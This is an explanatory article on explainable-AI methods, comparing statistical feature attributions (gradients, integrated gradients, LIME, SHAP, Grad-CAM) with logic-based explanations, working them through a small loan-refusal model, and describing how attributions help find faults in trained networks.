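# Statistical and logic-based explanations of AI systems, and what each is good for

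## What it means to explain a model, and at what level of detail

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Its methods fall roughly into two families. Statistical methods produce numbers and pictures that show which inputs influenced a system's output. Logic-based methods produce statements, such as rules and known facts, from which the output follows. Common advice in the field is to use statistical methods for engineers looking for faults in a model, and logic-based methods for doctors, lawyers, loan officers and others who have to reason about the subject the model deals with.

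Explanations usually concern a trained model, which is a function that takes inputs and returns an output, and whose exact form comes from examples instead of a programmer's instructions. The inputs, or features, might be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a radiology report or the entries on a loan application. The output might be a label ("pneumonia"), a number (a credit score) or a piece of text. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the outputs agree well enough with the known answers for the training examples. If the model is a small decision tree, a person can read what it has learned directly from the tree. A large neural network has many millions of parameters, often billions, and even someone who can inspect them all will learn almost nothing from them about why the network labels one X-ray as pneumonia and another as healthy.

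A model that does well on tests still needs explaining, because it can score well by relying on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) warn that a medical model that exploits a peculiarity of its training data may do badly on records from a different hospital.

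### One output or the whole model

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish local explanations, which cover a single decision (why did the model classify this picture as a car?), from global ones, which cover the model's logic as a whole. An applicant turned down by a bank wants a local explanation of her own case, while a regulator who suspects discrimination wants a global one of how the bank's model treats everybody.

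*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) gives decision rules as an example of global explanation and saliency methods as an example of local explanation. For images, saliency methods produce heat maps, which are laid over the picture in colour to show how much each pixel contributed to the output. But logic-based explanations can also be local, such as a proof that one applicant fails the bank's criteria, and statistical explanations can be global, such as a ranking of features by their average influence over a hundred thousand applications.

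Some writers distinguish "interpretable" from "explainable" in a related way. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2020) uses "interpretability" for a static property of a model, the degree to which a person can read it and break it into parts. "Explainability" there concerns the reasons available at run time for a particular prediction. Many other writers use the terms interchangeably.

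### Granularity

The granularity of an explanation, meaning how fine or coarse it is, has three parts. Vocabulary is the set of terms the explanation uses, which may be pixels, rules, or concepts (properties with names people understand, such as "striped"). Coverage is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation accounts for, from one case up to the whole model. Detail is how much the explanation includes of what could be said about those cases in that vocabulary. Each part can change while the other two stay fixed, or nearly so.

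| Explanation | Vocabulary | Coverage | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map with a score for every pixel of a photograph | pixels | one case | high |
| Outline around the one region that mattered most in the photograph | pixels | one case | low |
| "An earlier default led to the refusal" | named facts | one case | low |
| The five facts with the most influence on a bank's decisions overall | named facts | whole model | low |
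| Rule book of 3,000 rules that reproduces all the bank's decisions | rules about named facts | whole model | high |

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses different vocabularies to explain the same neuron, one of the small computing units of a neural network, in a model for photographs of birds. The method searches for a short combination of concepts that matches the neuron's activity. The researchers tested concepts for the whole bird (shape, colour, species), concepts for parts of birds, and all of them together. The mixed vocabulary gave the closest match, but the separate ones still revealed more about what the neuron recognises. Because the explanations have a fixed maximum length, the mixed version leaves out concepts that add little to those it already includes, so the details hidden by the limit depend on the vocabulary.

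A more formal treatment comes from Lemeire and Buijsman (2025), in *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity*. Take a classifier *b* that returns 1 or 0 for every input, and let *S_b* be the set of all inputs for which it returns 1. An explanation of why a particular input *x* got a 1 then describes some set *S_G* that contains *x* and lies wholly inside *S_b*:

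*x* ∈ *S_G* ⊆ *S_b*

The explanation states a sufficient condition, so anything that fits the description gets a 1. That leaves open how large *S_G* should be and which terms should describe it. Suppose a network recognises coffee in a photograph of a dark brown, foamy drink. If it also recognises coffee when the drink is lighter, "dark brown" makes the set needlessly small, and "brown" describes the network's behaviour better. "Rounded shapes" is probably too wide, even if it fits every picture tried so far.

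Once the size of the set is settled, one still has to choose the terms. For a pigeon that pecks at anything bright red, bright orange or bright yellow, one can list the three colours or write "brightly coloured", and in this example both descriptions pick out the same cases. Lemeire and Buijsman prefer "brightly coloured" because one measurement, the brightness value in a standard colour scheme, tests for it. They reject a similar substitution for a pigeon that pecks at red things and yellow things. One could coin the word "redow" for red-or-yellow, but anyone testing for redow still has to test for red and then for yellow, so the new word saves nothing. They measure such savings by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that does a given job, which here is sorting the inputs that fit a description from those that do not. No algorithm can compute that length in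 general. They use it to compare candidate explanations and do not claim to find the best possible one.

Researchers who classify explanations also separate these properties. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) records whether an explanation is global or local separately from its content and format. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) lists sparsity and the use of concepts as separate design criteria, where sparsity means how few of the available features or concepts appear in the explanation.

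The alternative is to treat granularity as a single scale, as Atakishiyev and colleagues do in their 2025 survey. They put coarse explanations, which everyone including regulators can follow, at one end, and fine explanations of individual weights and activations, meant for developers, at the other. Domain experts get a mixture that starts coarse and becomes finer: first a pneumonia-like pattern with fever, cough and an abnormal chest X-ray, then a 2 cm opacity in the lower right lung and the words "new infiltrate" in the radiology report. The scale helps match explanations to readers, but it combines detail, vocabulary and coverage. In the pneumonia example, the detail increases while the coverage stays at one patient. At the developers' end, the vocabulary switches to weights, and the coverage can grow to the inner workings of the entire model. The scale has no place for a full account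 of the whole model in plain language, which a regulator might want.

A more detailed explanation is not always better, either. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) disputes the view that the ideal explanation is an exact account of the mechanism with as little abstraction as possible. It is unclear whether a network is best studied at the level of its layers or at a smaller scale, and nobody would propose studying machine intelligence atom by atom.

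### Statistical and logic-based explanations

A statistical explanation consists of numbers about how inputs, data or internal parts relate to a model's output, often shown as a picture. The most familiar kind is feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to one output. A heat map is a feature attribution for an image. Atakishiyev and colleagues show one for text, using a chest report that a language model had classified as free of abnormality. They applied LIME, which masks features at random and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the output. The word "no" had the highest score, which is useful to know about the classifier but gives no information about hearts or lungs.

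A logic-based explanation consists of statements from which one can derive the output by rules of inference. The textbook example, which Atakishiyev and colleagues use in the 2020 paper, runs: all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal. The list of facts and rules by which a system derived a conclusion is its proof trace. They point out that someone asking about this conclusion may want either of two things, an account of how the premises combine or an account of what "man" and "mortal" mean. If the same system concluded that Socrates is a duck, a reader would object at once on grounds of meaning, without looking at the derivation. (The account of the derivation they recommend to people debugging the mechanism, which already muddies the usual division of labour.)

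Philosophers of science described both logical and statistical explanations long before machine learning researchers did. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim treated a scientific explanation as a deductive argument in which the event follows from true statements, including laws of nature. Later philosophers gave statistical relationships a larger role. Wesley Salmon held that if the world is not deterministic, some explanations will always be statistical, however much we learn. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) finds a similar shift in AI, from early rule-based systems towards methods that summarise each feature's importance in a number.

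The term "statistical explanation" also has a narrower use. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020), a catalogue of explanation types for designers of AI systems, uses the term only for numerical evidence about how likely an outcome is. Its sample question is what percentage of people with a condition have recovered. Unlike a feature attribution, which describes the model, this percentage describes patients and would stay the same if the hospital switched to another model. Proof traces are close to the catalogue's "trace based" explanations, which set out the steps a system took to reach its recommendation.

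### Hints and proof histories

In a 2020 paper, Atakishiyev and colleagues argue bluntly for giving the two families different jobs. They write that rule-based systems can explain in detail how the system operates, which suits an end user who needs to understand a prediction. They call heat maps for image networks superficial "hints" and class such methods as "debugging techniques for opaque AI systems". A heat map identifies the pixels that contributed most to the network's final activations but takes no account of what the picture means. They think physicians and lawyers would rather have reasons in the vocabulary of medicine or law. One of their examples is a network that recognises objects in a scene. A heat map will not help a lay user understand why the network mislabelled something, but it may help a researcher work around the weakness at design time. In the work they cite, researchers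 corrected the network's confidence scores with an external knowledge graph, a database of how things in the world relate to one another.

Chari and colleagues reach a similar view by considering what users need. Simplified approximations of a model's decision function leave out users' context and background knowledge, so they are often better suited to experts or debugging. Neither paper tests the claim by giving people both kinds of explanation and comparing how well they do with each. The complaint about heat maps is also at least as much about vocabulary as about statistics, since a statistical explanation could attach a score to a medical description such as "opacity in the lower right lung".

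d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, make the positive case for logic. Neurosymbolic AI is the attempt to combine neural networks with logical reasoning, and a knowledge base is a store of facts and rules in a logical language. For an individual case, they hold, a knowledge base is "certainly more explainable" than a network, since it leaves "a trace (a proof history)" of why the outcome came about. The network has only the record of activation spreading through it. They concede that the advantage may vanish at the level of the entire model, where a large knowledge base may be no clearer than a large network. Random forests are their reminder. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, so it amounts to a set of logical formulas with probabilities, and people still find it opaque. The claimed advantage thus depends on coverage: a proof about one patient need mention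 only the rules that the derivation used, however many thousands of others the knowledge base holds.

How well a proof explains a system also depends on where the rules came from. If the system reasons from its knowledge base, the proof trace records what it did. If the rules were derived from a trained network, a proof built on them explains the network only as far as the rules and the network agree. Fidelity measures this agreement as how often an explanation's predictions match those of the model it explains. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb complain that many recent methods have dropped fidelity as a test of quality, which makes it easier for an explanation to seem excellent but be wrong about the model. They say that LIME, for example, can have very low fidelity.

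An explanation can have high fidelity to a model and still be false about the world. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from a spurious correlation, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. The rule "mark present, therefore pneumonia" would have high fidelity to the network but be useless as medicine, while a set of medically sound rules would have low fidelity. An engineer needs the rule about the mark, but a medical student should see only the medically sound rules.

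### A loan model to calculate with

A very small model allows anyone to work out explanations of both kinds by hand. Suppose a bank's model looks at three yes-or-no facts about an applicant:

- *D*: the applicant defaulted on an earlier loan
- *H*: the applicant's debt is high
- *L*: the applicant's income is low

The model refuses the loan if there was an earlier default, or if debt is high and income is low:

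refuse = *D* or (*H* and *L*)

The output is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance. The applicant who wants an explanation has an earlier default, high debt and a low income, so the output is 1.

Statistical methods also need an assumption about what other applicants look like. Here each fact is true with probability one half, independently of the other two, so the eight possible combinations of *D*, *H* and *L* are equally likely. Real debts and incomes are not independent, but the assumption simplifies the arithmetic. Because the whole rule is visible, unlike the inside of a neural network, a reader can check any explanation of the refusal against what the model does.

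## Computing feature attributions and drawing them

A feature attribution compares a model's output on one input with its outputs on other inputs. The methods differ mainly in which other inputs they use, and the user often has to choose those inputs. The simplest method uses very small changes to the input. The loan model's inputs are either true or false and can't be changed slightly, so the first example is a network for photographs.

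### Gradients

The gradient of a function gives the rate at which its output rises or falls as each input changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to make heat maps. Suppose a network gives a photograph I the score S_c(I) for a class c, such as "ship". For a particular photograph I₀ they compute

w = ∂S_c/∂I, evaluated at I = I₀

Near I₀, the network behaves roughly like a linear model with weights w, just as a curve resembles its tangent near the point where they touch. Each pixel in a colour photograph has red, green and blue values, so w contains three numbers per pixel. For each pixel, the heat map shows the largest absolute value of the three. The computation takes one backward pass through the network, and the user has almost no settings to choose.

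A large value marks a pixel where a small change would alter the score a great deal. That is a different matter from how much the pixel contributed to the score, as Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, point out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the difference with a function of one input:

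f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although it is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0. Large networks can also have flat regions where an input has a strong influence but its gradient is close to zero.

### Integrated gradients

The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose is to collect gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x. For photographs they use a black image, so following the path is like turning up the brightness from nothing to full. The attribution for input i is

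IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the distance the input has travelled. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is ½, the distance is 2, and x gets an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

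Exact attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. A computer has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps, so Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the computed attributions add up to this difference in output, and adding steps if they don't. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated the integral to within 5 per cent, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

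Choosing the baseline is harder. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the formula into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients. If the distance is zero, the attribution is zero whatever the gradients are. A pure black pixel therefore always gets zero attribution with a black baseline, even if the network recognises a black cat by its fur. Switching to a white baseline means the fur can get attribution, but a white wall behind the cat cannot.

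An average input used as a baseline need not resemble any real input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the Lorenz-63 system, three equations with chaotic behaviour, and uses the system's mean state as the baseline. All three variables get little importance near the centre of the system's range, as expected, because inputs there barely differ from the baseline. The paper considers it an advantage that an explicit baseline makes clear what question is being asked. But it warns that a mean state may never occur, especially when there are many variables, and that a model's outputs there may be unreliable because it wasn't trained on such inputs.

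*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measures how much the choice of baseline matters, using 500 photographs and a standard image network. On a quality score where higher is better, integrated gradients got 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper promotes a rival method, which was a reason to look for weaknesses in integrated gradients.

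Evaluation scores can't settle which baseline is right on their own either. A common test, deletion, replaces the pixels with the highest attributions one after another and records how fast the model's output falls. Whoever runs the test has to choose what replaces the pixels, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that this choice changes which methods score best, even for a linear model. Integrated gradients is among the best methods when zeros replace the pixels, but the set of best methods changes when random noise is used.

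Another option is to average over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes a method called expected gradients, which draws the baselines from a reference distribution, usually the data. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one baseline, but the user still has to choose the distribution.

### LIME

Gradients require access to the inside of the model. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only the ability to run the model on new inputs. It works as follows:

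1. Divide the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels ("super-pixels").
2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of pieces missing. In a text the words disappear; in a photograph the patches turn grey.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original.
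5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the pieces present, using no more than K pieces.

The weights of the linear model are the attributions. If z is a copy, f(z) the model's output for it and g(z) the linear model's prediction, the fitting step minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here D measures distance from the original x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The result is the weighted sum that best imitates the model around this input. The user has to choose the pieces, what replaces them and how many copies to make, as well as K, D and σ. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes.

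In the loan example, changing σ can change the scores for the same model and the same applicant. Removing a fact here means changing it from true to false, which gives eight possible versions of the refused applicant. With equal weights for all eight, the best linear fit is 0.75*D* + 0.25*H* + 0.25*L*. It predicts 1.25 for the actual applicant, although the model's output is 1. If σ is so small that only the original and the three versions with a single fact removed have any weight, the best fit is a constant 1, because the bank refuses all four. Default, debt and income then all score zero.

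The choice of pieces also limits what an explanation can show. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", greying out patches cannot reveal this, because the sepia tone is spread across all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that a linear model may fit badly even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well it fits on the copies and showing the user the result.

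### The Shapley values of the refused applicant

The weights LIME gives the copies are a matter of judgement. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) set out to remove that judgement by stating conditions the scores should meet. The scores should add up to the difference between the model's base output and its actual output. A feature that is missing from the input should score zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score should not fall. Only the Shapley value meets all these conditions. It comes from the branch of game theory that studies how to divide the proceeds of cooperation. *A Practical Tutorial on Explainable AI Techniques* (Bennetot, Donadello and colleagues, 2025) compares it to dividing a restaurant bill by working out what the bill would have been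 without each diner.

Imagine learning the facts about an applicant one at a time. Let v(S) be the model's average output over all applicants who match this one on the facts in S. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in the average when fact i joins the facts already known. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i.

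For the loan model, one can compute every v(S) by counting applicants. If no features are known, the bank refuses five of the eight possible applicants: the four with an earlier default, and the one without a default who has high debt and a low income. So v is 5/8, or 0.625. If only high debt is known, four applicants remain and the bank refuses three, so v is 0.75. Knowing only that income is low also gives 0.75. If an earlier default is known, or both high debt and low income are, the bank refuses every remaining applicant and v is 1.

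We could learn the three facts in six orders. In the order debt, income, default, for example, the debt raises the average from 0.625 to 0.75 and the income raises it to 1, so the default adds nothing.

| Order of learning the facts | Default adds | Debt adds | Income adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| default, debt, income | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| default, income, debt | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| debt, default, income | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
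| debt, income, default | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| income, default, debt | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| income, debt, default | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| **Average** | **0.208** | **0.083** | **0.083** |

The averages are exactly 5/24, 2/24 and 2/24. They sum to 9/24, or 0.375, the difference between the average output of 0.625 and the applicant's output of 1. Shapley values thus describe how the facts about the applicant move the prediction from the average output to the applicant's.

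The average over all applicants is one baseline, but the bank could instead compare the refused applicant with one particular person. To compute v(S), it would then take the facts in S from the refused applicant and the rest from that person.

| Comparison | Output there | Default | Debt | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight possible applicants, averaged | 0.625 | 0.208 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| One person with no default, low debt and adequate income | 0 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
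| One person with no default, high debt and adequate income | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the attribution for debt drops to zero because the comparison person also has high debt. Income now counts for as much as the default. All three rows are correct, but a refused applicant who sees only the last could conclude that her debt played no part, unless the bank also tells her whom it compared her with.

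Three facts give eight combinations, but thirty give more than a billion, so software normally samples the combinations. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does this with a weighted regression like LIME's, but its weights come from the Shapley conditions and are largest for copies with almost all or almost none of the features. SHAP is their name for the whole approach. Sampling makes the answer vary. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces the variation to the sampled combinations, the background data that fill in the missing features, and the randomness in training the model.

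The loan example assumes that the features are independent. When features are correlated, there are two common ways to define v(S), which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls marginal and conditional. The marginal version fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, while the conditional version averages only over cases that match the known ones.

Suppose a simpler model refuses anyone with an earlier default, and half of all applicants have one. The application form also records whether a debt collector has ever called. The model ignores this, but it is true of exactly the same people. For a refused applicant, each version divides a difference of 0.5 between the two facts. The marginal version gives all of it to the default. The conditional version gives 0.25 to each, because either fact is enough to predict the refusal. Someone checking which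 inputs the model uses would want the marginal version, but computing it means running the model on applicants who cannot exist, such as a defaulter whom no collector has called.

### Drawing the scores

A short bar chart is usually enough to show feature attributions for tabular data, with different colours for features that count towards the outcome and those that count against it. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a patient's sneezing and headache count towards a diagnosis of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

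Drawing attributions for images takes more decisions, which can change what a viewer concludes. Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that grades diabetic eye disease by drawing positive attributions in green and negative ones in red over a grey photograph of the retina. The rims of the lesions were positive and their interiors negative, so the network was apparently relying on the boundaries. If the researchers had ignored the attributions' signs, as in the gradient maps described earlier, both rim and interior could have looked like evidence for the disease.

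The smooth blobs in many published heat maps come from another method, Grad-CAM. A late layer of an image network contains feature maps, small grids that record where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the results and sets anything negative to zero. The result is a coarse grid that becomes a blurred patch of colour when stretched over the photograph. It shows roughly where the evidence for a class lies, but leaves out any evidence against that class.

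### Statistics over many cases

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To make one for debt, take every applicant in the data, set debt to "low" for all of them while leaving everything else alone, and average the model's outputs. Then do the same with debt set to "high". In formula form, for feature j and value u,

PD_j(u) = (1/n) Σ_k f(applicant k with feature j set to u)

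where n is now the number of applicants. For a numerical feature such as income, one repeats this for a range of values and joins the points into a curve.

In the loan model, the average refusal rate is 0.5 with low debt and 0.75 with high debt. The difference of 0.25 comes entirely from the quarter of applicants with a low income and no earlier default, who go from acceptance to refusal. The other three quarters get the same decision either way, but the averages alone could be misread as a modest effect on everybody. Correlations are a problem here too, because setting one feature to the same value for everybody can create applicants who could not exist.

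Calculating error rates by subgroup requires no baseline and no access to the model's internals. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants who would have repaid, an error rate of 10 per cent. If 900 of the applicants live in towns and 72 of them are refused, the town rate is 8 per cent. The other 28 refusals fall on the 100 rural applicants, a rate of 28 per cent. An attribution for a single applicant could not have shown this difference, because attributions involve only the model's outputs, not the correct answers. Correct answers can be difficult to obtain, though, because a bank does not normally find out whether someone it refused would have repaid. Rates for small groups are also imprecise. With only 100 rural applicants, the 28 per cent rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

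A third approach is to look for patterns across many explanations. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a way to do this in 2019, when people usually had to look through heat maps one by one to understand an image classifier. Their method first computes a heat map for every image of a class using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output score and passes it back through the network. At each layer, every unit divides its share of the score among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. The method then shrinks the maps to a common size and uses a clustering algorithm to group those that look alike. A measure of how well separated the groups are suggests which ones deserve attention, and a person examines those few.

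The method sorted one classifier's photographs of horses into four groups. In one group, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two, it relied on a photographer's source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The same method showed that a neural network labelled some aeroplanes correctly because of the padding added to make the pictures square, which people inspecting the maps by hand had missed.

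A cluster of similar heat maps can suggest what a network relies on, but this still needs to be tested. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found that five attribution methods, including LRP, highlighted watermarks on cat and dog photographs even when the network had never seen a watermark in training.

### Current recommendations, and how far the methods agree

Most of these methods remain in regular use. Bennetot and colleagues recommend that developers start with SHAP for tables and Grad-CAM for images. SHAP and LIME are the two methods that need no access to the model's interior, and recent evidence somewhat favours SHAP. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found it more stable than LIME in a comparison on synthetic data, and notes that versions of SHAP built for particular types of model also run faster.

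For images, a recommended method may suit only one kind of network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight image models. Some were convolutional networks, the older design for which Grad-CAM was developed, and others were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. In a conventional test that compares the heat map with a box around the object, Grad-CAM and its close relative did best on most models but poorly on transformers with a simplified form of attention. Much of their apparent advantage disappeared when the test used exact outlines instead of boxes. Attention rollout gave very stable maps that were bad at locating the object, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose a method.

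Different methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of features and 0 means no relation. Changing the settings of a single method can also produce explanations that disagree, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) reports for models that detect floods in radar images.

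The two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the entire output to the first number, since it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign half to each number, since the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". According to *GRANITE* (2026), the main sources of disagreement are interactions of this kind and the treatment of correlated features. It proposes dividing the cases into regions where these have little influence, so that the methods agree within each region.

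Changing the model can affect attributions as much as changing the method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) concerns models of different types that make the same predictions but get different attributions. This can happen because attributions also depend on the models' outputs for altered inputs, which may differ.

When methods agree, they may share a weakness. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 internal features of a language model and compared the scores with the effects of altering those features directly. In the part of the test that used a small neural network, the correlation with the size of the effect was 0.279 for SHAP and 0.278 for integrated gradients. Neither reliably indicated the effect's direction. A developer who ran both and got matching results would have learned little about whether either was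 right.

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. For the loan example, one line would cover the main ones: the Shapley values are exact, they are relative to the average of eight equally likely applicants, and the three facts are treated as independent. A heat map from integrated gradients needs at least the baseline, the number of steps and a note on whether the colours distinguish positive from negative attributions.

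## Using statistics and heat maps to find faults in a model

Atakishiyev and colleagues regard heat maps as debugging tools, but their usefulness to a researcher depends on the fault. The network may rely on the snow behind a wolf to identify the animal, it may have learned from wrong labels, or a software error may have overwritten some of its parameters. No single method reveals all of these faults. A heat map shows only what affected the score, so the researcher has to know enough about the subject to tell whether it should have.

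### From suspicion to repair

A search for a fault can go as follows:

1. State the suspected fault as a claim that could turn out false, such as "the network calls a knee arthritic because of the hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray". Uneven error rates across subgroups or a cluster of odd heat maps can suggest one.
2. Choose a method that could show this fault, and inputs in which it would show. A heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.
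3. Apply the same method, with the same inputs and settings, to a model without the fault.
4. Change the suspected cause and see whether the output changes. One can paste the tag into X-rays that lack it, or retrain the network on X-rays with the tag cropped out.
5. Repair the training data, the parameters or the software that prepares the inputs.
6. Repeat the test from step 4, and check that the model still does well on ordinary cases.

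The comparison model in step 3 only has to be free of the one suspected fault. A perfect model is rarely available, but retraining on data without the suspected cause will often remove that fault.

The loan model shows why the comparison helps. Suppose a programmer rewrites the bank's software and leaves out the income condition, so that the model becomes refuse = *D* or *H*. Both versions refuse the applicant with an earlier default, high debt and a low income, so her result gives no sign of the error. Her Shapley values do change:

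| Version | Default | Debt | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: *D* or (*H* and *L*) | 0.208 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Faulty: *D* or *H* | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

The zero for income suggests that the new version ignores it. The value for the default has also fallen, even though both versions treat defaulters identically, because the faulty version refuses more people on average (0.75 instead of 0.625), which leaves less to divide among the facts. A change in the attributions is therefore a reason to investigate, but it may not point to the faulty part. The bank can confirm the error by running both versions on someone with no default, high debt and an adequate income. The original accepts this person and the faulty version refuses.

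### Faults in the data, the parameters and the inputs

Training chooses the parameters θ that minimise a loss L(X_train, Y_train; θ), and the trained model then computes f_θ(x_test) for a new input x_test. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) classify faults by whether they enter through the training data (X_train or Y_train), the parameters θ or the input x_test. They planted faults of each kind in image networks and checked whether 15 attribution methods revealed them.

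For the first test, the researchers trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, placing every bird against sky and every dog against bamboo forest. The network then classified bare backgrounds with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had certainly learned to use the background as a shortcut. The researchers compared each heat map with a reference that put all the weight on the background, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When the reference also took into account how the method scored the bare background, all 15 methods reached similarities of 0.78 to 0.98. With a plain reference that weighted the background evenly, 13 methods reached 0.44 to 0.70, and two variants of the gradient method stayed below 0.08. Most methods did point to the background, though less cleanly than the higher figures suggest.

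Wrong labels were much harder to see. The researchers flipped the labels of one in ten training images. For each mislabelled image, they compared the heat map from a network trained on the wrong label with the heat map from a network trained on the right one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods, probably because a heat map shows where the evidence is, and the evidence in a picture of a dog is still in the dog when the label is "bird".

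To test whether heat maps reveal faulty parameters, researchers replaced the trained values in a standard image network with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. Some methods produced almost the same maps as before, even though the upper layers no longer contained anything the network had learned. These included guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals as it passes the score back through the network, and some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. An engineer using these methods could therefore see a sensible heat map from a network that had stopped working.

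To test unsuitable inputs, the researchers gave small pictures of clothes to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on general photographs, and compared the resulting maps with those from a network trained on clothes. With integrated gradients, the maps from the digit network had a visual similarity of 0.69 to those from the clothes network, but the rank correlation between the pixel scores was −0.003. The maps therefore looked moderately alike but ranked the pixels in unrelated orders, so it helps to compare the pixel scores as well as the pictures when checking for this fault.

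Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for three of the models were:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
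|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of a picture. Participants rejected the models with wrong labels, random parameters or unfamiliar breeds, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. Heat maps should have mattered most for the model that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that its maps didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some still recommended it, and with integrated gradients the median recommendation was the same as for the sound model. The researchers caution that almost anyone can recognise a wrong label on a dog. People who test a model in a field they don't know might rely more on the explanations.

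### Faults that nobody suspects

An engineer who takes over a finished model usually doesn't know what faults it has. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations would alert the engineer to them. In its example, an engineer receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that the network relies on a hospital tag.

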